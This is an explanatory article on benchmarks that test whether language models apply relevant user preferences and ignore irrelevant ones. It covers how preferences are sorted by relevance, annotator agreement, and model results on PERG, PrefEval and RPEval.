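# Relevant and irrelevant user preferences in robustness tests of language models

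## What is tested when a language model is given a user's preferences?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models and can now store information about a user, for example an occupation, a diet or a preference for short answers. This information makes many replies more useful, but it also adds to the text the model receives, which can change an answer that should have stayed the same. Researchers have begun to test for this by asking a model a question with and without a statement of the user's preferences. They check whether the reply is still correct and whether it follows the preferences where they apply.

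PERG, the benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025), tests models with both relevant and irrelevant user preferences. For example, an assistant might have notes that a user prefers concise answers and is vegan, two preferences that come from the paper. If the user asks it to define natural language processing, only the preference for concise answers is relevant. A good reply is correct and short, and doesn't mention food.

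### How a preference reaches the model

The simplest way for users to give a language model their preferences is to type them into a box in the settings menu. ChatGPT has had one since July 2023, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the text entered there applies to all chats. Claude has an equivalent. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* distinguishes account-wide preferences, which apply to every conversation, from project instructions, which apply only to chats inside one project.

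Preferences can also come from memory, which the assistant writes itself. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save individual details during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and picks out what seems worth keeping, and the 2026 release relies on a more capable version of that process. According to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, Anthropic's Claude has similarly kept a running summary of each user's role, preferences and favored formats since March 2026, on both free and paid plans. ChatGPT can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

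The move from settings box to background process matters for testing because a background process also collects things the user mentioned in passing. Someone who types a sentence into a settings box has at least decided that the assistant should know it. Even details that users save on purpose can be of narrow use. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a favorite color, which is relevant to very few questions.

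However the assistant learned of a preference, the model receives it as text alongside the question, often in the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's first message. The wording around the preference varies and can lead the model to treat it quite differently. When custom instructions first appeared, the programmer Willison, in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, reported the text that another developer had extracted from ChatGPT. It included a warning that the user's profile "is not relevant to 99% of requests" and an instruction to consider how closely the request was related to the profile before answering. Okite and colleagues, in their basic test condition, state the preference and then add: "Tailor your answer to their preference." If the preference is "I am vegan" and the user asks for a definition, the model can only sensibly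 ignore that instruction.

Products also differ in when they give the model this text. Willison found in a later post that Claude fetched past conversations through visible tool calls, while ChatGPT automatically included details of earlier chats at the start of every new one. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT looks for past context when it is likely to improve the response. A common way to select text is retrieval, in which a separate, smaller program compares the question with stored text and passes on the closest matches. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, giving the model the five most similar past exchanges and warning it in the prompt that perhaps none of them would be useful.

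A system can therefore mishandle an irrelevant preference at two points. The retrieval step can pass it to the model, and the model can then use it. A test that places preferences directly in the prompt, as PERG does, examines only how the model uses them. In a product with a good filter, fewer irrelevant preferences might reach the model.

### Preferences, instructions, beliefs and facts

In this setting, a user preference is a statement of what someone likes or wants in general. Users also tell assistants many other things, some of which should change the answer.

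An instruction such as "Define natural language processing in one sentence" concerns the task at hand, so the model doesn't have to decide whether brevity applies. It does have to decide when a user has said "I prefer concise answers", because the user was talking about answers in general and may not have had this question in mind. Okite and colleagues make the same distinction in their test material. They require a preference to be general enough to apply across many questions, so they exclude a wish to have simultaneous equations solved by substitution, which they count as a constraint. OpenAI similarly advises its users to use memory for recurring context and not for one-off details.

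AI products do not clearly separate preferences from instructions. One version of Anthropic's help page invites users to describe their "preferences", while another labels what appears to be the same box "Instructions for Claude" and gives nearly the same suggestions for filling it in. OpenAI's examples of preferences include an order not to mention a certain person again, the statement "I'm vegetarian", and the fact of living near San Francisco. Grouping these together is reasonable when building an assistant, since all three should shape some later reply, but it makes testing harder because they matter in different situations. An order to drop a subject always applies, a diet matters when food comes up, and a user's location can change which answer is true, as when the user asks what time the sun sets.

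Unlike a preference, a belief is a claim about the world and may be false. Suppose the user had written, "I think natural language processing just means speech recognition." A model is right to shorten its definition for someone who likes short answers, but if it narrows the definition to fit this belief, it makes an error by deferring to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In the failures discussed here, information about the user also makes the answer worse, but the cause is different. The mistaken belief implies a particular wrong answer, while being vegan or preferring concise answers doesn't imply any answer to the question.

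Some personal facts change the right answer. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is a good choice for back pain, the usual answer is wrong if the user is late in pregnancy. A food allergy similarly changes the answer to a question about what to order in a restaurant. An assistant that ignored such facts would be dangerous. A tester who included them among the preferences would mark good replies as failures for differing from the replies given without those facts.

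Some real statements combine a preference with a fact about the user. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a user who says, "I dislike eating seafood due to an allergy", which expresses both a taste and a medical fact. "I am vegan" is also phrased as a fact, though it mostly expresses a lasting preference about food and other products. It is safe to use in the running example because the question there is about the definition of natural language processing, which does not depend on what the reader eats.

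### What a robustness test is

A robustness test changes something that should not matter and checks whether the result changes. A tester might reword an exam question without altering its meaning, or shuffle the answer options. A model that answered correctly before should still do so. Okite and colleagues describe earlier work as studying whether models maintain their performance under perturbation, meaning small changes to the input, or under deliberate attack.

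To test the effect of a user's preferences, the tester picks a question *x* whose correct answer does not depend on who is asking, and records model *M*'s reply without any preferences, *M*(*x*), as a baseline. The tester then asks the same question with a set of preferences *P* added and everything else held fixed, and compares the new reply, *M*(*x*, *P*), with the baseline.

The comparison is less simple than with shuffled options, because a preference is sometimes supposed to change the reply. If the baseline definition of natural language processing is a correct paragraph, adding "I prefer concise answers" should make the definition shorter but keep it correct. A second paragraph of the same length would fail to follow the preference. Defining the field as "software that translates between languages" is brief, but it mistakes one application for the whole field and leaves the user worse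 off than the long version would.

Adding "I am vegan" to a request for a definition should change nothing of substance in the reply. The model might get the definition wrong, or it might get it right but add a comparison to sorting vegetables or a closing offer of plant-based recipes. Such additions are over-personalization, the use of a personal detail where it does not belong, and a tester who checks only for factual errors will miss them. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which features of the reply each preference may change, depending on whether the preference is relevant to them. Relevance can be harder to judge than it is for veganism and a definition.

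### What LaMP measured

Earlier benchmarks for personalization mostly measured how well a reply fitted the user. The most widely used is LaMP (Language Model Personalization), which Salemi, Mysore and colleagues released as a preprint in 2023 and published in a conference version in August 2024. It has seven tasks. In three, the model chooses a label: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a person will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will give a product. In the other four, it writes a news headline, a paper title, an email subject line or a tweet in the style of a particular author.

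Each user profile in LaMP is a record of what the person wrote or chose before, such as a journalist's earlier articles with their headlines. It contains no stated preferences, so the model has to infer them from the record. These records are long and, as Salemi and colleagues note, not every entry is relevant to the input, so they retrieve a few entries and put those in the prompt. The score measures how closely the output matches what the user actually did. For labels, it is accuracy or, with star ratings, the size of the error; for written text, it is ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences the output shares with the user's own version.

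Retrieval substantially improved accuracy on the citation task. Without a profile, a small model trained on the task chose the correct one of two papers 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 60% with a random entry from the researcher's own record and to 69% with the entry the best retriever chose.

Accuracy in these tasks, though, means matching what a particular user did. Four stars is the correct rating because this reviewer gave four stars, and another reviewer's correct rating would be different. LaMP has no questions whose answers should stay the same when the profile changes, so it can't test whether a profile makes a model get such questions wrong. In the writing tasks, a headline that misreports the article can still score well if it shares enough words with the journalist's headline.

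One comparison in LaMP is close to a test of irrelevant material. When the task was to generate paper titles, giving the model one random entry from the author's record produced a slightly lower ROUGE score than giving it no profile (0.409 against 0.418), while a well-matched entry raised the score to 0.440. The drop is too small to be strong evidence, and random entries are not necessarily irrelevant. Salemi and colleagues concluded that retrieving the right entries is crucial, but they did not examine how the model handles a bad entry.

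LaMP is still in use. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) describes it as the standard testbed for personalizing a model through its prompt. *Less Is Personal* (2026) reports results on six of its seven tasks, using the same measures of accuracy, rating error and word overlap.

### What PrefEval measured

PrefEval, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, comes closer to how people use assistants. It pairs 1,000 preferences with 1,000 questions on everyday topics such as travel, shopping and entertainment. Each preference appears in three forms, for 3,000 items in total. In the explicit form, the user states the preference. In the other two, the model must infer it, either from which suggestions the user accepts or rejects, or from a passing remark in a longer conversation about something else. Up to about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated conversation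 then separate the preference from the question.

The questions are designed so that an ordinary, unpersonalized answer would probably violate the user's preference. For example, a user who has said "I don't like jazz" later asks for travel tips for New Orleans, where most lists of sights include jazz. Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, grades each reply with four yes-or-no checks: whether it violates the preference, acknowledges the preference, invents a preference the user never expressed, and is helpful. In a multiple-choice version, only one of four options suits the user.

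With ten turns of conversation between an explicit preference and the related question, and no reminder, the six main models followed the preference in only 10 to 17% of cases, averaged over the topics. Adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the earlier discussion raised Claude 3 Sonnet's rate from 13% to 99%, so the model could evidently find and apply the preference but seldom did so unprompted. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and some later models did better without a reminder. On restaurant questions, OpenAI's o3 followed the preference 71% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-4o.

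None of the four checks tests whether a response is true. Zhao and colleagues list this among their limitations, and treat fact-checking as a separate matter outside the scope of their work. A recommendation for a quiet New Orleans restaurant that does not exist could pass all four checks. A check for truth would be hard to add because most of the questions ask for suggestions, which have no answer key.

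One PrefEval experiment included irrelevant preferences, although Okite and colleagues state that neither LaMP nor PrefEval considers them. After a first preference, Zhao and colleagues scattered others on different topics through the conversation, up to 20 in total, and then asked a question that concerned only the first. Claude 3 Sonnet, with the reminder, followed the first preference more often as the number of others grew. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the additional statements drew more of the model's attention to preferences in general. If so, the model might also apply preferences that have nothing to do with the question. The experiment could not detect this because the graders checked only whether the reply respected the first preference.

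OpenAI's testing in 2026 has a similar form, at least in the example it gives. To find out whether ChatGPT's new memory works, OpenAI can check that a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. Asking for a definition of natural language processing is a different test case, because the vegetarian's preference doesn't apply to the question. PERG was the first benchmark to pair questions like this, which have fixed correct answers, with irrelevant preferences.

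## What makes a preference relevant or irrelevant to a question?

For the PERG benchmark, Okite and colleagues call a preference relevant if it meaningfully pertains to the question, and irrelevant if it is semantically unrelated to the question. If a vegan who likes concise answers asks what natural language processing is, these criteria correctly make veganism irrelevant, but they conflict over conciseness. The preference for concise answers is irrelevant by the second criterion, since it is no closer in meaning to natural language processing than veganism is. It is relevant only because it affects how the model should write its answer, whatever the topic.

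Okite and colleagues also define relevance formally, with a function PrefRel(*x*, *P*) that equals 1 if the set of preferences *P* contains one that is relevant to the question *x*, and 0 otherwise. The formula has no rule for determining whether a preference is relevant. The researchers had a language model propose relevant preferences, each with an explanation, and one researcher reviewed the results. They chose five irrelevant preferences that were unconnected to the types of question in the benchmark, and used the same five throughout. One is a preference for vegan skincare products. The benchmark includes questions on anatomy and medicine, and a question about skin would share a subject with that preference. The preference still shouldn't affect the answer, but this would no longer be because the two are unrelated.

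### Sharing a subject and applying to the reply

A tester needs to ask separately whether a preference shares a subject with the question and whether it should guide the reply. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give a case where the answers differ. A user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks an assistant for audio to help them sleep. Both the preference and the request are about audio, so a retrieval step may well pass the preference to the model, which may then recommend fast tracks. The preference is related to the request but inapplicable, because following it would keep the user awake.

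A preference can also be relevant to a question without sharing its subject. The preference for concise answers, for example, applies to the question about natural language processing. Similarly, if a vegan asks for a good pair of hiking boots, a good recommendation would leave out the many boots that contain leather, even though neither the preference nor the request mentions it. A tester who looked only for a shared subject might label the preference irrelevant and then mark a thoughtful reply as a failure.

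Feng and colleagues tested how well similarity of meaning can substitute for judgment. They used a small model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorted preferences by how close they were to the user's request. This method correctly identified only 30% of the preferences that the assistant should have ignored. Across the three labels in their benchmark, RPEval, its accuracy was 36%, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. They tried only one such model, and a better one might be somewhat more accurate. But the sleep example suggests that a better measure of similarity wouldn't fully solve the problem, because music and sleep audio really are similar.

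A model that judges relevance directly can fail to recognize when a user's situation makes a preference irrelevant. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) kept a preference and a request fixed and changed only the user's situation, so that the preference should guide the reply in just one of the two situations. A classifier marked the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. In one pair, a user who likes mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order. The preference applies when the user is eating alone, but not when they are sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce.

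### Why a preference on the same subject may not apply

In the sleep example, the preference conflicts with the purpose of the request. Often, a preference doesn't apply because the reply is for someone else. Feng and colleagues describe a parent who likes to eat plenty of protein and asks for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has started to enjoy vegetables. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested chicken breast rolls, a beef salad and a stir-fry with shrimp, among other dishes, although the request gave no reason to add protein. In another case, a user who enjoys challenging routes asked for a family-friendly drive with children, and the model's suggestions included an unpaved road and a hike on an unrestored part of the Great Wall. Changes in who the reply is for are the largest of PairPref's eight categories of situation, with 296 of its 1,227 pairs.

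The wording of some preferences limits when they apply. In the guidelines that Feng and colleagues wrote for their annotators, a habit of eating fast food on weekdays is irrelevant to a question about where to eat on a holiday. Both are about meals, but the user has described only what they do on working days. A tester who shortened the preference to "likes fast food" would change the correct label.

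Practical constraints can also override a preference. PairPref includes a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit at a market stall for coffee from the self-serve urn. The user still prefers hand-poured coffee, but recommending it doesn't help because they don't have enough credit to buy it there.

These cases show that nobody can tell whether a preference is relevant without knowing the question and the situation. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that the user information relevant to personalization depends on the context. "Irrelevant preference" is therefore shorthand for a preference that is irrelevant to a particular request.

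### Preferences about presentation and preferences about content

A preference about how the assistant presents its replies, such as their length, tone or use of examples, is relevant to almost any question, because every reply has a length and a tone. Preferences about what a reply recommends or discusses, such as food, travel or films, are relevant to few questions, since most don't involve those subjects. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes behavioral preferences, which include tone and reasoning style and often stay the same across tasks, from topical preferences, which concern what the user prioritizes in a given context.

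The relevant preferences in PERG are all about presentation. Okite and colleagues had a model propose them, instructing it to write preferences that might affect how an answer is presented or explained but should not affect the final answer. They sort these preferences into five groups: clarity, examples, context, thinking and creativity. One user wants practical examples, another wants concepts broken down step by step, and another wants historical context and the origins of words. The irrelevant preferences all concern content: skincare, paid learning materials, scheduled and self-paced classes, and team-building retreats.

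If a model makes more mistakes with relevant preferences than with irrelevant ones, the cause could be their relevance, or an instruction to add examples could simply disrupt an answer more than a remark about skincare does. This ambiguity is hard to avoid when questions have fixed answers, because a content preference that applied to the substance of the answer would usually change that answer. A benchmark could still include presentation preferences that don't apply.

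*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant on writing to someone on the user's behalf, such as a court clerk, a bank's loan officer or a tax official. Each of ten invented users has five preferences about presentation, for example a humorous tone, emojis, bold formatting or a nickname. On average, only 1.7 of the five suit a given message. A letter asking a court for more time to file a document should not contain jokes and emojis, even if the user enjoys them in everyday chat. Bold formatting might be fine in a message to a tax official, but humor would not be. Presentation preferences apply to almost any question only when the reply is meant for the user, and here someone else will read it.

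The distinction between presentation and content is also not entirely sharp. A preference for historical context adds facts to a response, so in one sense it changes the content. If the question has a fixed answer, a tester can allow the explanation to include this history but require the answer to stay the same. If a request has no fixed answer, such as a request for a list of restaurants, a preference is about content if it changes which restaurants belong on the list, and about presentation if it changes only how the list describes them.

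*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition based only on correctness, in which a description is irrelevant to a task if it should not influence whether the model's answers are correct. The descriptions are assigned to the model, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", whereas PERG describes the user. By this definition, a name is irrelevant to mathematics. Expertise in history is relevant, even though the subjects differ, because the researchers expect a model playing a historian to be worse at mathematics than one playing a mathematician.

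Applied to users, this definition would also make "I prefer concise answers" irrelevant, since a user's taste for brevity should not affect whether an answer is correct. The definition helps testers decide what must stay the same in a robustness test, but not which replies should become shorter, so they also need a definition that covers presentation.

### A procedure for sorting preferences

A tester can begin sorting a preference by writing a good reply to the question as if nothing were known about the user. This step is best done before looking at the preference, because Feng and colleagues found that people and models who see a request and a preference together often assume the preference must be used, and so judge too many preferences applicable.

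The tester then imagines a helper who knows the subject, the situation the user has described and the preference. The preference is relevant if it would lead this helper to change the content or presentation of the reply, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant preference that shares a subject with the question is related but inapplicable. Finally, the tester records the decision with a one-sentence reason, so that someone who disagrees can see whether the dispute is about the facts, the user's situation or the meaning of the preference.

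Designers of preference-following tests already use a comparison of this kind to write their questions. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) adopts PrefEval's rule that an unpersonalized answer should probably violate the preference, and gives the example of a user who prefers companies with unlimited sick days. In a good test question, the user mentions moving to Seattle and asks for a suitable employer. In a bad one, the user asks which companies have the most generous sick leave, which gives the preference away, so a model that had never seen the preference could still satisfy it. The sorting procedure would return "nothing" for the bad question, even though the preference fits it. A tester should drop such a pair, since the reply would look the same whether the model followed the preference or ignored it.

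Feng and colleagues also ask whether the user would have had the preference in mind when making the request. A vegetarian ordering food always would, while someone checking the weather would almost never think of their liking for Sichuan cuisine. This check works well for preferences about content but less well for preferences about presentation, because someone who asks for a definition may be annoyed by a long answer even if they weren't thinking about length when they asked.

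The table shows the procedure at work on eight pairs.

| Preference | Question or request | Good reply without the preference | Same subject? | What changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I prefer concise answers | What is natural language processing? | A correct paragraph | No | Presentation | The user will read the reply and likes short ones |
| I am vegan | What is natural language processing? | A correct paragraph | No | Nothing | Diet has no bearing on the definition |
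| I am vegan | What are good sources of protein? | Meat, fish, eggs, beans and tofu | Yes | Content | The user won't eat the first three |
| I am vegan | Does gelatin contain collagen? | Yes, in broken-down form, from animal skin and bones | Yes | Nothing | The fact is the same for everyone |
| I prefer free courses to paid ones | Which part of a cell makes most of its energy supply? | The mitochondria | Loosely | Nothing | The user is not choosing a course |
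| I like music with a strong rhythm | What can I listen to so that I fall asleep? | Slow, quiet music or the sound of rain | Yes | Nothing | A strong rhythm would defeat the purpose |
| I love very spicy food | What snacks should I buy for a toddlers' party? | Mild, soft snacks | Yes | Nothing | The snacks are for other people |
| I like jokes and emojis | Write to a court clerk to ask for more time to file | A short, formal letter | No | Nothing | The clerk will read it, and the occasion is formal |

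### Hard cases

A good answer to a question about gelatin would tell any user that it comes from animals, so a helper who knows the user is vegan doesn't need to add that it isn't vegan. An extra sentence about agar, a seaweed-based substitute, would do little harm, but turning the answer into a guide to vegan desserts would be over-personalization. A tester who allows the extra sentence should say so in the recorded reason, or a strict grader will count the sentence as an error.

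The question about protein sources is a request for advice on what to eat, so the vegan's preference changes the list. A small change in wording would make the preference irrelevant. If the user asked which of cooked chicken breast, cooked lentils or tofu usually has the most protein per gram, the answer would be chicken breast for everyone, and answering "lentils" to suit a vegan would be wrong.

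The preference for free courses is a simplified version of one that PERG treats as irrelevant, an aversion to learning materials that require payment. It would become relevant if the user asked how to learn biology. Some assistants end their answers with suggestions for further study, and the preference would apply to those suggestions, but the question about cells doesn't call for any. The tester should judge relevance by what a good reply would include, not by what a particular model tends to add.

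A preference based on taste is irrelevant when the user is choosing for someone else. Loving chili, for example, is no reason to serve it to toddlers. A preference based on principle may still apply. A vegan buying a wallet for a father who likes leather might be happy to buy him a leather one, or might refuse to pay for leather at all. "I am vegan" doesn't make clear which, so careful testers could reasonably disagree about whether the preference is relevant. Rewording it as "I don't buy animal products for anyone" would remove the ambiguity.

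Preferences also differ in strength. A vegetarian who asks for a restaurant needs one with vegetarian food, while someone who likes spicy food might enjoy a Sichuan restaurant but would also be fine with a good Italian one. Either preference could change the content of the reply, but only the first has to. RPEval has a separate label for preferences that may improve a reply without being essential to it. With only two labels, the tester has to either count an optional preference as relevant and penalize good replies that ignore it, or leave it out of the test.

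Yoon and colleagues left out doubtful cases. Their annotators marked a preference as applicable only if using it would be appropriate and helpful, and as inapplicable if it would break the norms of the situation, strike the wrong tone or distract from the task. They kept a case only when all three annotators agreed. They also excluded situations where the right tone depends on the relationship, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists, even with detailed guidelines. Leaving out doubtful cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier than everyday use, where an assistant still has to respond in such cases.

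## How well do people and models sort preferences by relevance?

Feng and colleagues measured how well people and language models sort preferences by relevance. In the sorting task of their benchmark, RPEval, a person or model sees a request with one or more preferences and gives each preference one of three labels. *Ignore* is for irrelevant preferences and means that the assistant should answer as if it didn't know the preference. The other two labels are for relevant preferences. *Support* means that the preference could improve the reply, but a general reply would also be fine. *Dominate* means that the user would reject a reply that didn't follow the preference. If someone asks where to eat on a holiday, the weekday fast-food habit mentioned earlier gets Ignore, a liking for spicy food gets Support, and being vegetarian gets Dominate.

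### How Feng and colleagues built the data

The team wrote 20 everyday scenarios by hand and had GPT-4.1 expand them to 100. GPT-4.1 then wrote about 800 short requests before writing any preferences. Writing the requests first kept them natural, because a request written to go with a known preference might hint at it. For each request and each label, GPT-4.1 then wrote roughly five to ten preferences that should get that label, about 15,000 in all. For example, a taste for horror films would be a preference to ignore when planning a family trip.

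GPT-4.1 also revised the preferences and scored each item against a written standard, which covers whether using the preference in this way is reasonable, whether the user would have had it in mind, and whether it matches the focus of the request. The team kept the 8,255 items with full marks: 5,012 Ignore, 2,366 Support and 877 Dominate. The team told GPT-4.1 to word weak preferences plainly and strong ones more emotionally. This helps a reader tell Support from Dominate, but tone alone may give away the label.

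For the test set, two people independently labeled about 1,000 items without seeing the existing labels. Both chose the existing label for 91.86% of the items. Annotators who disagreed with a label then read the model's reason for it and either admitted a mistake or stood by their answer. After this step, the team kept another 4.37% of the items and discarded the other 3.77% instead of relabeling them. This left 953 items: 691 Ignore, 129 Support and 133 Dominate.

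Feng and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that the roughly 7,000 unchecked labels are also fairly reliable. But they report that people agreed with only about 80% of the labels in another random sample of the items with full marks, so the unchecked items may contain many more errors than the test set.

### Results for single preferences

Feng and colleagues tested two open models, the small Qwen2.5-7B and the large DeepSeek-V3, along with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The prompt told the models to decide whether and how to use each preference. The table gives the share of correct labels. Its last two columns are for requests with several preferences.

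| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Average | Several: each label | Several: all labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

When the correct label was Ignore, people chose it 86% of the time and the models between 6% and 38%. Random guessing would give 33%. People also made nearly all their mistakes on these items, so they share the models' tendency to find a use for every preference, but much less strongly.

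A model can score high on one label just by choosing it too often. Qwen2.5-7B got 84% of the Support items right but few of the others, which suggests that it answered "Support" most of the time. The average over the three labels is a fairer measure, and the best model averaged 0.66, compared with 0.95 for people.

The comparison favors people, though, because the annotators had the full written standard with examples, while the models had only a one-line description of each label. GPT-4.1 had written preferences to fit the Ignore label and approved them against the standard, but without the standard it chose Ignore for only 28% of such items. When the prompt included a worked example and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the four models' scores on Ignore rose to between 0.28 and 0.46. RP-Reasoner, a more elaborate prompting method by the same team, raised GPT-4.1's score to 0.70. So part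 of the gap seems to come from what the models were told.

### Results for several preferences

In a harder version of the task, each request came with either three to eight irrelevant preferences or a mixed set that also contained one to three relevant ones. Feng and colleagues scored this version in two ways. Suppose that request *i* has *K*ᵢ preferences and the model labels *c*ᵢ of them correctly. Micro accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, Σ*c*ᵢ / Σ*K*ᵢ. Macro accuracy is the share of requests for which every label is correct, so that *c*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ. If a model gets three out of three labels right for one request and four out of five for another, its micro accuracy is 7/8 and its macro accuracy is 1/2. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "macro" usually refers to an average over classes.)

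People had a macro accuracy of 0.73, while no model did better than 0.06. Feng and colleagues conclude that having several preferences makes the task much harder. But macro accuracy counts a request as correct only if all its labels are correct, so it falls quickly with the number of preferences even if each judgment is as easy as before. If each label is independently correct with probability *a*, all five are correct with probability *a*⁵. That is about 0.70 for *a* = 0.93 and 0.03 for *a* = 0.5, close to the measured results.

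The models labeled irrelevant preferences more accurately in groups than alone. GPT-4.1 chose Ignore for 52% of them when it saw a list of only irrelevant preferences, compared with 28% when it saw them one at a time, and the other three models also improved. The items differed between the two settings, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it doesn't suggest that the individual judgments became harder. Macro accuracy still matters to users because one misapplied preference can spoil a reply.

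### Are more capable models worse at ignoring preferences?

Feng and colleagues say there is an inverse scaling effect, meaning that more capable models do worse. Scores for the Ignore label do fall from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for GPT-5. But Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest of the four models, had the lowest score, so the labeling results show no steady trend. The scores are also imprecise. They are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 items per label, and with so few items, a score of 0.28 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

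The claim has more support when models write replies, which is a different skill from choosing them. Lu and colleagues found that even newer models that can pick a suitable reply from a list often misuse the preference in their own answers. In Feng and colleagues' writing test, Qwen2.5-7B correctly left out an irrelevant preference 38% of the time, while the larger models did so only 2 to 8% of the time. This advantage disappeared when the models were prompted to reason step by step about the user's preferences.

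A small model may also leave out irrelevant preferences only because it uses preferences less in general. Yoon and colleagues tested ten models on formal messages. Mistral 7B, a small model, misapplied the smallest share of unsuitable preferences (38%) but followed only 50% of the suitable ones. Among the large models, GPT-5.2 misapplied 41% and Gemini 3 Pro 86%, so size alone predicts little. Comparing several sizes of the same model would test the claim better.

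### Why similarity of meaning does not separate the labels

Many assistants choose which stored memories to use by ranking them by similarity to the request, as *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes. This method got only 36% of RPEval's labels right. It did best on Dominate, at 52%, perhaps because a preference that must be followed is usually about the subject of the request. On Support it got only 26% right. As in the sleep example, a preference can be close in meaning to a request without applying to it.

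Similarity also misses relevant information in conversations about other subjects. For example, a good workout routine depends on the user's age, which may have come up only in a conversation about something else. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such cases. On its hardest part, the retrieval systems tested placed a relevant conversation among the top five results less than 4% of the time. The benchmark deliberately pairs each request with relevant conversations that are unlike it and irrelevant ones that resemble it, so this result doesn't measure how often similarity fails in ordinary use.

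They also found that in PrefEval the relevant conversation was closer to the question than a randomly chosen one in 98.7% of cases. A system could therefore find the right preference in PrefEval by matching topics, without judging relevance. Test builders who label their data by similarity create the same weakness. They tend to mark a preference as irrelevant only when it is unrelated to the question, and so leave out the related but inapplicable preferences that are hard for models.

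### How much people agree

A model can't be expected to match the labels perfectly if people disagree about what the labels should be. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had three people judge 3,969 pairs of a request and a preference or fact about a user, drawn from real conversations. Each person marked about 20% of the pairs as relevant. Two people who each picked 20% at random would still agree on 68% of the pairs, mostly because both would call most pairs irrelevant. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

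κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators' average κ was 0.43. At these rates, that means they agreed on about 82% of the pairs, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 40 to 60% of the pairs as relevant. The models agreed with each other (κ = 0.60) more than the annotators did (κ = 0.43), but agreement between models and annotators was lower (κ = 0.30). This last figure is more fairly compared with the annotators' 0.43 than with a perfect 1, though 0.43 may be somewhat too high because the annotators could see the models' votes while labeling. The reported figures imply that the majority of annotators considered only about 18% of the test pairs relevant, so answering "irrelevant"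 every time would have matched the majority on about 82% of them. The best of the five models matched it on 72%.

Some of the disagreement between models and people may come from the written rule, which counted a preference or fact as relevant if it would change the reply in any way, including its tone or examples. In one case, a user described as creative asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a small model, labeled the description relevant because a creative person might like examples from composing. That label is defensible under the written rule, but the annotators evidently applied a stricter one. After training on their labels, the same model labeled the description irrelevant, reasoning that a basic definition should stay the same for everyone.

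Annotators tend to agree much more when the case is clear. Two annotators reached a κ of 0.985 on 200 of Lu and colleagues' pairs, after the team revised the descriptions of the users' situations. Three trained annotators in *PrefDisco* (2025) reached only 0.46, on a version of kappa for more than two people, when they judged which preferences mattered for a task. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which asked people whether test questions were relevant to a particular use, found that when annotators disagreed, both often had plausible readings of "relevant". Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from incomplete descriptions, which more careful annotators wouldn't fix.

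On RPEval, people matched the Ignore label 86% of the time and got every label right for 73% of requests with several preferences. A model that scores much higher may judge relevance better than people do, or it may have learned patterns specific to GPT-4.1, which produced most of the data. The models that Feng and colleagues tested scored so far below people that disagreement over labels can't explain the gap.

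### Labeling preferences for a test

At least two people should label each pair of a question and a preference, without seeing each other's labels or a model's. They need a written rule that states whether a small change in tone or examples is enough to make a preference relevant. Yoon and colleagues considered having a language model assign the labels, but decided against it because its judgments were inconsistent when relevance depended on the context. Their three annotators agreed unanimously on 94.3% of candidates. All three were co-authors, so outsiders who knew only the written rule would have been a stronger check.

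Testers should report raw agreement together with kappa and the share of each label. RPEval gives only the raw agreement for its relevance labels, which was 91.86%. If the annotators used the labels in the same proportions as the final test set, they would agree on about 56% of items by chance, so kappa would be at least 0.81. That is good agreement for a judgment of this kind, but GPT-4.1 had written the items to fit their labels.

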